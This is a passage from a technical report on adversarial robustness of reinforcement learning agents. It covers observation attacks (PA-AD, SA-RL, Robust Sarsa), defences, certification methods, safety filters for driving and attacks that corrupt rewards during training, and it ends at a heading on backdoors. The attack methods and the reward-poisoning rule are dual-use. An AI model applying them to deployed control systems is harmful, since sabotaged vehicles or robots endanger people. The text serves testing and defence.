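Wang shows that an attacker does not always need the critic. If a policy is optimal and gives better actions higher probabilities through a softmax function, those probabilities contain the information the critic would supply. The attacker can then maximise the mismatch, measured by cross-entropy, between the policy's original and altered action probabilities. In the game SpaceInvaders, this attack lowered hardened agents' scores significantly more than two older objectives did, but in the simpler game Boxing the differences were small. The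 proof assumes an optimal policy, which a trained network at best approximates.

### Choosing the moment, and planning ahead

Some attackers can interfere only occasionally. They need a way to recognise the moments when a bad action costs the most. Kos and Song's attack on Pong perturbed only frames in which the agent's own value estimate exceeded a threshold. Liang and colleagues, who wanted to protect such moments, measure a state's importance as

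w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the difference between the predicted returns of the best and worst actions. In Pong it is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and small when the ball is far away.

A timed attack tries to do the most harm per perturbed step, and it needs value estimates as well as a way to compute perturbations. It suits a threat model that limits the number of perturbed steps, as with a GPS jammer that can transmit only briefly. If the threat model allows a perturbation at every step, the adversary can still leave some observations alone, so the best timed attack can't do better than the best unrestricted one.

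To find the worst case, an attacker must plan ahead as well as choose when to attack. Suppose an undisturbed robot at a junction would earn a return of 10 by the short route, 9 by a path along a ledge and 6 by a long detour. An attacker who picks the route with the lowest value alters the robot's observations so that it takes the detour and earns 6. An attacker who plans ahead sends it to the ledge, then alters its observations again so that it falls, for a return of −10. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call the first kind of attack myopic and prove that the common rules of thumb for choosing perturbations can miss the strongest adversary.

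A critic trained on ordinary runs has the same blind spot, because its value for the ledge assumes that the attacks stop. The strongest adversary instead satisfies an equation by Zhang and colleagues that counts its own later attacks:

V(s) = min E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

where the minimum is over all permitted s̃, and the policy chooses action a after seeing s̃. V(s) is the return from state s if the adversary does its worst from then on. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the exact answer, because each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. A computer can do this for a small grid. But if each of HalfCheetah's 17 readings could take just ten values, there would be 10¹⁷ states. Testers therefore train a network to approximate the answer.

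### Three attackers that learn

*Robust Sarsa*, also by Zhang and colleagues, trains a new critic for the finished agent. They found that the critic left over from the agent's own training is often a poor guide, and a tester may not have it at all. The new critic is trained on runs of the agent so that its prediction for one action matches the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next action. An extra penalty discourages predictions that change sharply when the action changes slightly, which makes the gradients more useful. The attack then picks the permitted s̃ that minimises Q(s, π(s̃)). This requires the policy's weights and enough runs to train the critic. Robust Sarsa accounts for the long-term effect of the current action but assumes that the agent acts undisturbed afterwards, so it can overlook the ledge.

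*SA-RL*, introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, removes that assumption by making the attacker a reinforcement learning agent. The tester freezes the policy and trains a second network that sees the true state, outputs an altered one, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. Gleave and colleagues trained their opponents in much the same way, except that this attacker edits the observation instead of moving a body. SA-RL doesn't need the policy's weights, and it would find the strongest adversary if training succeeded perfectly.

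In practice, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning may not find the worst case. It has to output as many numbers as the observation contains, which is manageable for 17 readings but not for an Atari policy's 28,224 pixel values. Like any reinforcement learning run, its training can also settle on a mediocre solution, which makes the policy under test look more robust than it is.

*PA-AD*, by Sun and colleagues, splits the work between two components to keep the learning problem small. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the policy's action. An "actor", which doesn't learn, uses the policy's weights to compute an altered observation that pushes the action that way. In an Atari game the director chooses among directions for at most 18 action probabilities, and the actor turns this choice into thousands of pixel changes. For a policy that always picks the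 same action in the same state, Andam and colleagues describe the actor's task as finding the permitted s̃ that minimises

‖π(s̃) − â‖²,

where â is the action that the director wants.

In theory, this division does not weaken the attack. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest adversary always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in the chosen direction, so the director only has to search over directions. In practice, the actor's gradient step may fall short of that limit, and the director's training can fail. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also needs the policy's weights.

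On hardened Atari agents, PA-AD found weaknesses that simpler attacks missed. Liang and colleagues tested an agent trained with a defence called RADIAL on the game BankHeist, allowing attacks to change each pixel by up to three brightness levels. The agent scored 1,178 undisturbed, 1,176 under ten-step PGD and 508 under PA-AD. Tested with PGD alone, it would have seemed almost perfectly robust. The more sophisticated attack isn't always stronger, though. For an ordinary agent in the same game, PGD cut the score to 0, while PA-AD only cut it to 102.

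### What 2,328 attackers found

Training a learned attacker requires choosing settings such as its learning rate, and a bad choice produces a weak attacker. Earlier evaluations typically tried between 30 and about 200 attackers per agent. In two studies from September 2026, Andam and colleagues used 2,328: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 Robust Sarsa. The search spaces they list contain 776 combinations of settings, so the total corresponds to three random seeds for each.

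They tested on HalfCheetah with ε = 0.15, on the one-legged Hopper with ε = 0.075, and on the two-legged Walker2d with ε = 0.05. The software scales each reading by its standard deviation, so a budget of 0.15 allows changes of up to roughly 15% of a standard deviation. Every policy had two layers of 64 neurons and was trained with PPO for 2 million steps. The researchers ran each attacker against its target for 1,000 episodes and averaged the middle half of the returns. So the "worst case" in these studies is the typical result under the most harmful attacker, and single episodes could be worse.

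According to the companion paper by Andam and colleagues, the full set of attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours for each defence on each body, of which PA-AD accounted for 935, SA-RL for 275 and Robust Sarsa for 172. Eight defences on three bodies took 33,168 CPU-hours, not counting the tests used to choose which agents to report. That averages only 36 CPU-minutes per attacker, but a HalfCheetah policy of this design has about 5,700 parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Gigaflow's driving policy. Nobody has published a search of this kind for a VLA with billions of parameters, which would have to be run at every step of every attacker's training.

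WocaR-RL, a defence that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains an additional critic to estimate the return under the worst attack and steers the policy towards actions that this critic rates highly. The full method also includes a regulariser, which penalises the policy during training for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. Andam and colleagues first tested each defence without components borrowed from other methods, so they left out the regulariser, and then tested WocaR-RL with it.

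| Body | WocaR-RL without regulariser | Regulariser alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 → −89 | 4,903 → 3,796 | 4,786 → 4,397 |
| Hopper | 3,317 → 596 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 3,147 → 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 → 185 | 6,129 → 401 | 4,800 → 4,444 |

Each entry gives the undisturbed return followed by the return under the most harmful of the 2,328 attackers. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL without the regulariser had the best undisturbed return of the six defences in the first study and by far the lowest worst-case return. Adding the regulariser lowered the undisturbed return by 880 points and raised the worst-case return by almost 4,500. On Walker2d, the two components gave substantial protection only when used together.

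On HalfCheetah, the much larger search supports the original claim for the full WocaR-RL method, so the −89 does not show that WocaR-RL doesn't work. The search found a worst case of 4,397, close to the 4,269 that Liang and colleagues reported after training about 100 attackers each with SA-RL and PA-AD. The two studies disagree about the reduced version. Liang and colleagues found that on Hopper it still beat agents trained against learned attackers, but it came last in the 2026 tests. The two studies used different network designs and tuned the defence separately, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

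The 2026 figures may be optimistic for two reasons. The researchers trained many versions of each defence and reported the one that did best against the same attackers, so returns would probably be somewhat lower against new attackers. They also developed the defences that performed best in their studies, and presumably know best how to tune those. Even so, no defence in either study had a worst case above 1,570 on Hopper, where the best undisturbed return was 3,555.

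### Attackers don't carry over from one defence to another

To test whether attacker settings that work well against one defence also work well against others, Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences. They took the most harmful 5% for each defence (about 22 combinations) and compared the lists by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists. The overlap was low. A tester who reuses the settings that beat an older defence may therefore run a weak attack on a newer one and overestimate its robustness.

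The researchers report this without explaining it, but a likely reason is that the attacker faces a different learning problem with each policy. Almost any perturbation lowers a fragile policy's reward, so even a crude attacker learns quickly from the results. A smooth policy hardly reacts to most perturbations, so the attacker has to explore longer before it finds a sequence that works. Learning rates and exploration bonuses that suit one problem can easily be wrong for the other.

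The most effective type of attack also varies. Across the first study's 18 combinations of defence and body, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return in 10, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in 1, even though PA-AD had the most attackers. Liang and colleagues, however, found PA-AD the strongest against all five hardened HalfCheetah agents they tested. Part of the difference may be because Andam and colleagues rewrote the attacks, including the loss that PA-AD's actor uses.

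Testing one Walker2d agent with only one type of attack would have been badly misleading. The agent had trained alongside PA-AD attackers and earned a reward of 5,781 when not attacked. The most harmful SA-RL attacker reduced this to 4,701, the most harmful PA-AD attacker to 3,737, and Robust Sarsa to 1,624. Robust Sarsa also needed the least computation.

How many attackers are enough? If a fraction p of the possible settings would expose a weakness, the chance that n random choices include at least one of them is

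1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, 7 choices have a 30% chance of success and 59 have a 95% chance. With p = 0.1%, reaching 95% takes 2,995 choices. In an experiment with Robust Sarsa, Andam and colleagues compared random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings with their full grid. None of the random searches beat the grid, but the larger ones came close. A few dozen well-spread attackers of each type may therefore be enough to compare defences during development, though they can miss a rare weakness. The formula covers only the kinds of attack in the search, not methods that nobody has invented yet.

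### Why the average attacker is the wrong one to report

When a tester has thousands of returns, one per attacker, the mean and median can favour the less robust policy. Suppose policy A earns 5,000 against 95% of attackers and zero against the other 5%, while policy B earns 4,500 against all of them. Policy A has the higher mean, 4,750, and the higher median, 5,000. But an adversary who can choose among these attackers will use one that reduces A to zero, so B is more robust.

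Andam and colleagues found this pattern in real results. They ranked five agents by their returns against 432 PA-AD attackers. The mean and the median both put first an agent that suffered catastrophic failures against some attackers. The minimum did not, and nor did conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst given percentage of attackers. If the returns in ascending order are J₁, J₂, and so on, then CVaR over the worst k attackers is

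(J₁ + J₂ + … + J_k)/k.

For 2,328 attackers, the worst 1% is about 23 of them.

The mean is misleading because it depends on how many weak attackers the tester included. Adding a thousand attackers with a useless learning rate raises a fragile policy's mean without changing the policy. CVaR only reduces this problem, since extra weak attackers also enlarge the group that counts as the worst 1%. Adding weak attackers doesn't change the minimum, but the minimum rests on a single training run. It makes sense to report both CVaR and the minimum, along with the list of settings.

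Which defence looks better can also depend on the percentage of attackers included in the average. On Walker2d, the researchers' own defence, Advis, beat the regulariser alone when they averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and lost when they averaged over more. The smaller percentage is the relevant one for a machine that could injure someone. These figures describe variation between attackers, and a CVaR over episodes or traffic situations would measure a different risk.

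### How large should the budget be?

Which defence looks best can depend on ε. On Hopper, under the Robust Sarsa attack, the return at ε = 0.05 was 2,006 with Advis and 1,366 with the regulariser alone. At ε = 0.1 the advantage nearly disappeared, with returns of 1,116 and 1,079. Andam and colleagues took their main values of ε from earlier papers, which makes results easier to compare, but those values aren't tied to the error of any real sensor. It is better to test at several values, so that a report can show the whole curve or the area under it.

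Budgets also depend on how the tester measures the size of a perturbation. A limit of 0.15 on each of 17 readings allows an overall length of up to 0.15 × √17, or about 0.62. Schott and colleagues limited the overall length to 0.3 in their main HalfCheetah experiments. If both groups scaled the readings in the same way, the 0.3 limit allows only about half the overall length that the 0.15 limit does.

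A test becomes meaningless if the adversary's budget is too large. Schott and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open terrain, the agent can recover even if an adversary erases nearly everything the agent observes. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing practically impossible, even for an agent with unlimited training against it. A policy that falls off does no worse than any other policy would, so its return of zero doesn't measure its robustness.

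Their *reward-preserving attacks* limit the disturbance by what a well-adapted agent could still achieve. Let Q* be the best achievable return from a given state and action without disturbance, and Q_min the best achievable return under the strongest disturbance in the original budget. An attack is permitted only if an optimal policy that has adapted to it can still earn at least

Q_min + α(Q* − Q_min).

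If Q* is 100, Q_min is 0 and α is 0.6, the best adapted policy must still be able to earn 60. This requirement may allow a large perturbation in open terrain but only a tiny one on the bridge. A fixed ε would be either too weak in open terrain or too strong on the bridge.

Schott and colleagues designed these attacks for training. On HalfCheetah, agents trained against one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength, while training against random strengths helped over a wider range. Agents trained with α = 0.6 did better than both groups at every strength tested, and kept more of their undisturbed return. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one simulated body and three training runs per setting, and the main comparison used the one-step critic attack, which is weaker than the learned attackers. The optimal adapted policy is also unknown for any realistic task, so Schott and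 colleagues substitute a slightly older copy of the agent, which means that whether a disturbance counts as survivable depends on how good the agent already is.

A stricter rule allows only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that under this rule a policy can be optimal both with and without the adversary, so robustness need not reduce performance. They argue that the states this excludes are negligible in complex tasks, but those states may matter most in safety tests. In the lane-change example, the best action may be to wait when a car is 12 metres behind and to move over when it is 15 metres behind, so the rule would exclude the error that causes the crash. Schott and colleagues' rule would allow that error if a careful driver who knew about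 it could still change lanes safely by waiting for a wider gap.

A tester can apply the same idea without computing an optimal policy. After an attack defeats the agent, the tester trains a new agent against that attack. If the new agent does well, the disturbance was survivable and the first agent's failure came from a real weakness. If the new agent also fails, either the task has become impossible or the training wasn't good enough, and the result doesn't show which. Testers of driving agents face the same problem when an attack generates traffic in which no driver could have avoided a collision.

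## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

Researchers can prove limits on how badly some policies perform under attack, but so far only for small networks, short episodes or very small disturbances. Such a proof is a *certificate*, a guarantee that no perturbation in the threat model pushes the return below a stated level. Together with the attacks in the previous section, it confines the worst-case return to a range:

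certified level ≤ J(π^wc) ≤ return under the strongest attack found.

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 100 without disturbances and 60 under the strongest attack tried, and a certificate guarantees at least 25. The worst case then lies somewhere between 25 and 60, and a better attack or a better proof could narrow that range. A certified reward of zero doesn't show that the policy is fragile, because a better proof might raise it.

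### Computing every possible output

The most direct method works out every output the network could produce when its input is within ε of the true value. Suppose a network reads one distance, x, with a true value of 1.0 and ε = 0.1. One hidden neuron computes 2x − 1 and another computes x, and both replace negative results with zero. The network outputs the first result minus the second, and the car brakes if this output exceeds −0.2.

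*Interval bounds* follow the range of each number through the network:

1. The input lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. The first neuron lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0.9 and 1.1.
3. The output lies between 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3 and 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

Since −0.3 is below the threshold, the method can't prove that the car brakes. But no single reading gives the first neuron its lowest value and the second its highest. The output is really x − 1, which stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so the car always brakes.

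*Convex relaxation* reduces this error by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. Here it gives the exact answer because both neurons stay positive. Where a neuron might or might not be cut off at zero, the method encloses its bent response between straight lines. This makes the bounds somewhat looser, and the looseness tends to build up from layer to layer. Andam and colleagues use this technique during training to limit how much a perturbation can change a policy's output.

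An agent can also use such bounds while it runs. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes an earlier method, CARRL, which computes the lowest value the network could give each action within the ε-ball and picks the action for which this value is highest. According to *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), CARRL works only with low-dimensional observations. CARRL's guarantee also covers only the network's estimate of the return, which may be wrong, according to *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021).

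Proving something about a whole episode is harder. If no perturbation can change any action, the return can't change either, but this proof fails if even one action is unproven. *Reachability analysis* instead starts with a set of possible states, computes every action the policy might take there and every state that could follow, and repeats this for each step. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes this as one of the more scalable approaches, but the computed sets become too large to be useful as networks grow. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at hundreds of neurons and calls direct verification of planners with millions intractable. It instead has the large planner propose a motion and a small, verified controller keep the robot close to it.

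### A correct bound that guarantees nothing

Another approach is to limit how far a perturbation shifts the policy's action probabilities and convert that into a limit on lost return. The bound from the first section does this:

J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ [2·R_max / (1 − γ)²] · E[D_TV].

With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and an average shift of 0.01, the permitted loss is 2 / 0.01² × 0.01 = 200, the full difference between the highest possible return, 100, and the lowest, −100. But for a policy that always picks the same action in the same state, a shift of 0.01 means only about one decision in a hundred changes.

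The bound is so loose because it uses no information about the task. With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead, so one changed decision in a hundred means about one change in that time, and the bound must allow for the possibility that this change could ruin everything afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 2 out of a maximum return of 10, which is informative. However, an agent making ten decisions a second would then give a reward one second away only 35% of its full weight.

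Bounds of this kind can still guide training. Andam and colleagues trained agents to keep the estimated loss below a chosen share of the return. To make this practical, they dropped one term and used the largest reward observed instead of the largest possible, so the result is no longer a proof. One HalfCheetah agent, trained with a tolerance of 20%, fell from 5,903 to 3,728 under the most harmful attacker, a loss of 37%. (The tolerance applied to discounted return and the test measured total return, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.)

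### Adding noise on purpose

*Randomised smoothing* provides a robustness guarantee by adding random noise to the agent's observations. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the agent sees almost the same mix of observations with or without the attack, so its behaviour can't change much. The method treats the network as a black box, which avoids the looseness that builds up when bounds are computed layer by layer.

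Wu and colleagues use it to certify single actions of agents that estimate the value of each action. At each step, they make 10,000 noisy copies of the observation, average the network's value estimates over them and choose the action with the highest average. After rescaling the averages to run from 0 to 1, call the best q₁ and the second best q₂. The action then stays the same for any perturbation of overall length up to

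r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.6, r is about 0.029. Spread evenly over an 84 × 84 image with brightness from 0 to 1, that is about a tenth of one ordinary brightness level per pixel. More noise raises σ but also blurs the difference between the actions. Agents playing Freeway coped with σ = 1.0, while in Pong the suitable range was only about 0.01 to 0.03.

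Kumar and colleagues certify the return of a whole episode, even if some actions change along the way. The agent adds fresh noise to every observation, and the tester runs 10,000 episodes without an attacker. If the agent reaches a given return with probability at least p, then under any permitted attack it still does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

B limits the combined length of all perturbations in the episode, and the attacker can spend it whenever it likes. Repeating the calculation for different levels of return gives a lower limit on the average. For p = 95%, the guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows:

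| Total budget B | Guaranteed probability of reaching the return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5σ | 87% |
| σ | 74% |
| 2σ | 36% |
| 3σ | 9% |

The proof is hard mainly because an attacker can watch the agent's actions and adapt. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for the purposes of the bound, no adaptive attacker is more harmful than one who uses the whole budget to change a single number in the first observation.

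In a one-point game of Pong and in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the certified average was higher than what undefended agents earned under attack. The smoothed agents also did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, though Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or their attack was weak. In a full 21-point game of Pong, the certificate was useless because the proof has to allow for a game in which one early perturbation spoils every later point, while in real Pong each point starts nearly afresh.

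Long episodes are a problem even without this effect. The HalfCheetah tests in the previous section allowed a change of 0.15 to each of 17 readings at every step. Over a standard episode of 1,000 steps, the combined length of these changes can reach 0.15 × √17,000, or about 20. Keeping B/σ at 1 would then require noise about 20 times as large as the normal variation in each reading, and no policy could function with that much noise.

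### Searching every branch, and later improvements

Wu and colleagues also use search to certify a lower bound on return. At each state, their algorithm finds every action that a perturbation of size ε could cause, tries them all in the simulator and records the lowest return at the end of any branch. In Freeway, this bound matched the return under a PGD attack for a wide range of ε, so the worst-case return is known for those values.

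But the guarantee covers only one starting state in a simulator without randomness, and the search can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Wu and colleagues stopped at 200 steps for the Atari games and 10 for CartPole. Each step's check also holds with only 95% confidence. By their formula, a search with 20 attackable states would have an overall confidence of 0.95²⁰, or 36%, unless the tester made each check stricter.

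Later work has improved the certificates without removing these limits. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes the lower bound on average return directly by optimisation, and Li, Panda and Xiang note that it also handles other ways of measuring a perturbation's size. In *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), Wang, Moore and colleagues instead changed the training to reward policies for a larger certified radius, which gave up to twice the certified return of earlier methods in tasks with a small set of actions. They also note that certified return generally falls rapidly to zero as the permitted perturbation grows, and that it is well below what the same agent earns without noise.

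Li, Panda and Xiang extend the guarantee to users who care about unreliable results as well as low averages. Their measure is

(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)] ≈ E[X] + (β/2)·Var[X],

where X is the return and a negative β penalises variation. Training with some aversion to risk generally raised the certified level, especially for larger budgets. Too much lowered it again, because the policies became overly cautious.

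### How large are the certified systems?

The table gives examples of the sizes that these works report.

| Work | Network | Observation | What the calculation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* | Hundreds of neurons (stated limit) | Not specified | All states the system can reach |
| Andam and colleagues (2026) | Two layers of 64 neurons | 17 readings | The range of outputs at one step |
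| Kumar and colleagues (2021) | Three convolutional layers | 84 × 84 image | Average return over 250 steps |
| Wu and colleagues (2021), Atari tests | Not specified | 210 × 160 colour image | Single actions over 500 steps, and lowest return over 200 steps |
| Wu and colleagues (2021), driving test | Not specified | 5 × 5 table of vehicle positions and speeds | Choice among five driving actions, and return |

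Gigaflow's driving policy has six million parameters, compared with about 1.7 million in a standard Atari network of the kind Kumar and colleagues used, so size is not the main obstacle to smoothing. Running 10,000 one-point games took only about an hour on one graphics processor. Smoothing is harder to apply to long drives and realistic disturbances, because they need more noise than the policy can tolerate. None of this work certifies a VLA, whose billions of parameters would also make thousands of test episodes require a lot of computation.

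### Filters that override the policy

A designer can also leave the policy unproved and add a simple rule that blocks dangerous actions as the car drives. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a model from Intel, supplies such a rule for cars. It calculates the gap a following car needs in order to stop in time if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. For a car that starts at constant speed, the version used by He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, is

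D_min = v_r·T − j·T³/6 + (v_r − j·T²/2)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and b_r and b_f are their braking rates. The rear car builds up its braking over a time T, at a rate j. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the rear car reaches 4 m/s² of braking in half a second, and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The required gap is then about 64 metres.

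In He and colleagues' system, the policy chooses among accelerating, braking, keeping its speed and changing lanes left or right. If a gap is too small, a filter sets the probability of the corresponding action to zero. In simulated motorway traffic, the complete system had no collisions, even when an attacker altered the agent's observations. The same attacks multiplied the collisions of several other agents. The system also included robust training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the filter.

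The filter takes distances and speeds from the same 15-number state as the policy, so one sensor error can affect both. In the example above, overestimating the front car's speed by 3 m/s cuts the calculated gap from 64 to 52 metres. In the lane change from the first section, a car 12 metres behind appears to be 15 metres behind, so a filter that requires a 14-metre gap would wrongly approve the manoeuvre. Separate sensors for the filter would help if they don't fail in the same conditions as the policy's sensors.

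The rule's assumptions about braking can also fail. A front car that hits an obstacle can stop faster than b_f allows, and a rear car on a wet road may not achieve b_r. Another weakness is that the filter from He and colleagues never forces the car to brake. When the gap ahead is too small, it forbids accelerating but lets the car keep its speed, and when the car behind is too close, it forbids braking.

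He and colleagues also ran their policies on a small real vehicle, but in an empty 8-by-8-metre space with no other traffic for the filter to avoid. They leave theoretical safety guarantees to future work.

### Disturbances outside the proof

Every certificate holds only for the threat model it assumes. A proof about small changes to each pixel does not cover the slight image rotation that made an Atari agent fail in Korkmaz's tests. A proof about sensor errors likewise does not cover worn tyres or a driver who behaves unlike anyone in the simulator. Smoothing has the same limit, because its 10,000 episodes provide evidence only about the environment in which they ran.

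Enlarging the permitted set would cover more of these cases, but it weakens the guarantee, often to nothing. Fog or an unusual pedestrian is also hard to describe as a set of allowed numbers. A certificate also cannot reveal a flaw in the designers' reward.

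## What happens when the training itself is disturbed?

A disturbance during training changes the policy itself. If a camera fault occurs while a driving policy is training, the network adjusts its weights to the faulty images. It may learn to cope with them, or it may learn the wrong behaviour and keep it after the camera is repaired. A fault that makes a finished policy swerve does not change the weights, so the swerving stops once the camera is repaired.

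Faults found late in training are also expensive to fix. Developers save copies of the network, called *checkpoints*, during training. If they find a fault near the end of a long run, they have to go back to the last checkpoint saved before the fault began, assuming they can tell when that was, and pay to repeat the training from there.

### Agents that adapt

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong until their performance had roughly levelled off. They then continued training while altering observations with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack. Scores fell and then recovered when they altered 20% or 40% of observations, but did not recover during the experiment when they altered 80% or 100%.

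The researchers then tested the resulting policies with and without an attack. Agents from the 20% and 40% runs scored almost as well as the original on clean images and better than the original when FGSM altered every image. Agents from the 80% and 100% runs did badly even on clean images, so the damage persisted without the attack. The gain in robustness might not hold against a stronger attack than FGSM.

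Such damage can take a while to appear. DQN trains on random samples from a *replay memory*, a store of the agent's recent experience, and at first most of that experience is clean. *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019), a follow-up that used the pole-balancing task CartPole, found that old clean experience helped maintain performance early in a heavy attack. The effect faded after about 50,000 steps, when new experience had overwritten the whole memory.

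Corrupted rewards don't always do lasting harm either. The survey *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) describes an attack that flipped the sign of rewards. The attack slowed learning, but the agent still found the best actions eventually. Presumably only some of the rewards were flipped, since an agent whose rewards were all flipped would learn to do as badly as possible.

### FullCycle

In *FullCycle*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025) disturbed observations, surroundings and rewards throughout training, first separately and then all at once. Their agents drove on a simulated five-lane highway with 19 other vehicles. At each step an agent could change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The researchers compared DQN with double DQN (DDQN), which reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate returns, and dueling DQN (DuDQN), which estimates the value of a situation separately from the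 advantage of each action. The settings list 200,000 training steps.

The observation attack used FGSM. For what the paper calls an action attack, the researchers placed stationary vehicles on the road, drawing their number from a Poisson distribution and their positions from a truncated normal distribution. The car still carried out whatever action the agent chose, so in this report's terms the attack changed the surroundings.

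The reward attack tracks r_max, the highest reward so far in the episode, and applies two rules at each step:

1. r_max ← max(r_max, rₜ)
2. If rₜ ≥ r_max, then rₜ ← (2 − ε)·r_max − rₜ

Here ε is a penalty factor, not a perturbation budget. The second rule applies only when the current reward equals or beats the record, and by then the first rule has set r_max equal to rₜ. The new reward is therefore

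(2 − ε)·rₜ − rₜ = (1 − ε)·rₜ.

When a reward equals or exceeds the highest so far, the attack cuts it by the fraction ε. It leaves other rewards unchanged. With ε = 0.2, a record reward of 1.0 becomes 0.8, but a later reward of 0.95 stays at 0.95. The agent then earns more by driving slightly below its best than by matching it. This fits the result that all three agents drove more slowly under this attack.

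Ma and colleagues used five measures: the average number of actions per episode, the first successful episode, average speed, the share of actions that were reasonable (such as staying on the road), and the success rate. An episode was successful if the car reached the time limit without a collision or an unreasonable action. The table gives all five measures for DQN but only the success rates for the two variants.

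| Disturbance | Actions per episode | First success | Speed (km/h) | Reasonable actions | DQN success | DDQN success | DuDQN success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.33 | 125 | 30.36 | 93.67% | 43.92% | 43.67% | 49.19% |
| Rewards | 50.40 | 146 | 28.20 | 100% | 34.85% | 45.53% | 41.39% |
| Observations | 15.49 | 55 | 28.90 | 90.99% | 0.6% | 0.64% | 0.5% |
| Stationary vehicles | 39.33 | 789 | 29.57 | 93.08% | 13.02% | 5.72% | 2.19% |
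| All three | 21.94 | 1,449 | 27.57 | 100% | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The observation attack cut the success rate from over 40% to under 1% for all three algorithms. A drop that large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. Stationary vehicles also clearly hurt performance, while the reward attack had a small, mixed effect.

### How far do FullCycle's conclusions hold?

The success rates cover all training episodes, including the early ones, so they depend on both how quickly an agent learned and how well it drove in the end. With stationary vehicles on the road, DuDQN first succeeded in episode 5,478. Its 200,000 training steps make about 6,400 episodes at an average of 31.25 actions each, so a success rate of 2.19% means about 140 successes. All of them must have come in the last 920 or so episodes, where the agent succeeded about 15% of the time. The overall rate doesn't show that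 the agent was slowly learning the task.

The experiment also doesn't separate bad learning from bad driving conditions. An agent that trains with false observations also drives with false observations, and would crash more often even if its learning were unharmed. Similarly, stationary vehicles make the task harder for any driver, and some arrangements may block the road completely. To tell these effects apart, a tester needs four results:

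| | Tested undisturbed | Tested with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained undisturbed | Normal skill | Harm from the disturbance while driving |
| Trained with the disturbance | Lasting harm from training | Whether the agent has adapted |

Behzadan and Munir tested these cases. FullCycle reports only running totals from training, so readers can't tell from it whether its agents would have driven well once the disturbances stopped.

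The combined attack produced the lowest success rates, but DQN's episodes lasted longer under it than under the observation attack alone, averaging 21.94 actions compared with 15.49. This is possibly because the agents drove more slowly under the combined attack and so took longer to hit something. The difference in success rates is also based on few successes. By the same arithmetic as before, DQN had about 6 successes in 9,100 episodes under the combined attack and about 77 in 12,900 under the observation attack.

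Ma and colleagues describe the effects as "high-confidence", but they don't report how much the results vary across runs with different random seeds, so readers can't tell whether the rise in DDQN's success rate under the reward attack, from 43.67% to 45.53%, is real. The episode of first success looks especially unreliable, since a single lucky episode can determine it and DQN first succeeded earlier under the observation attack (episode 55) than with no disturbance (episode 125).

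The setup was also small. The replay memory held only 200 steps, or about five episodes of normal length, so corrupted experience could replace everything in it almost at once. The memory in the CartPole study took 50,000 steps to overwrite. The paper gives no value for ε in either the observation attack or the reward attack, so readers can't judge how large the disturbances were. It presents its results as relevant to large models but tested none, and evidence is mixed on whether larger networks are more fragile.

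### A policy that learns the wrong task

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation on Duckietown Platform*, Hosseini, Houti and Qadir (2023) disturbed the training of an agent that steers using camera images. They used PPO in the simulator of Duckietown, an open platform for small self-driving robots. According to Duckietown's summary of the study, perturbed images led the agent to drive in circles, and tampered rewards led it to drive against the direction of the road. They left tests on a physical robot for future work.

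Anyone watching the agent that drove in circles would notice that it had failed to learn the task. The agent with tampered rewards had instead learned a different task, and its behavior would be easy to spot on a road. A subtler change to the reward might go unnoticed, especially if the evaluator calculates the agent's score with the same corrupted code, because the agent would then get a high score for doing the wrong thing.

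### Backdoors

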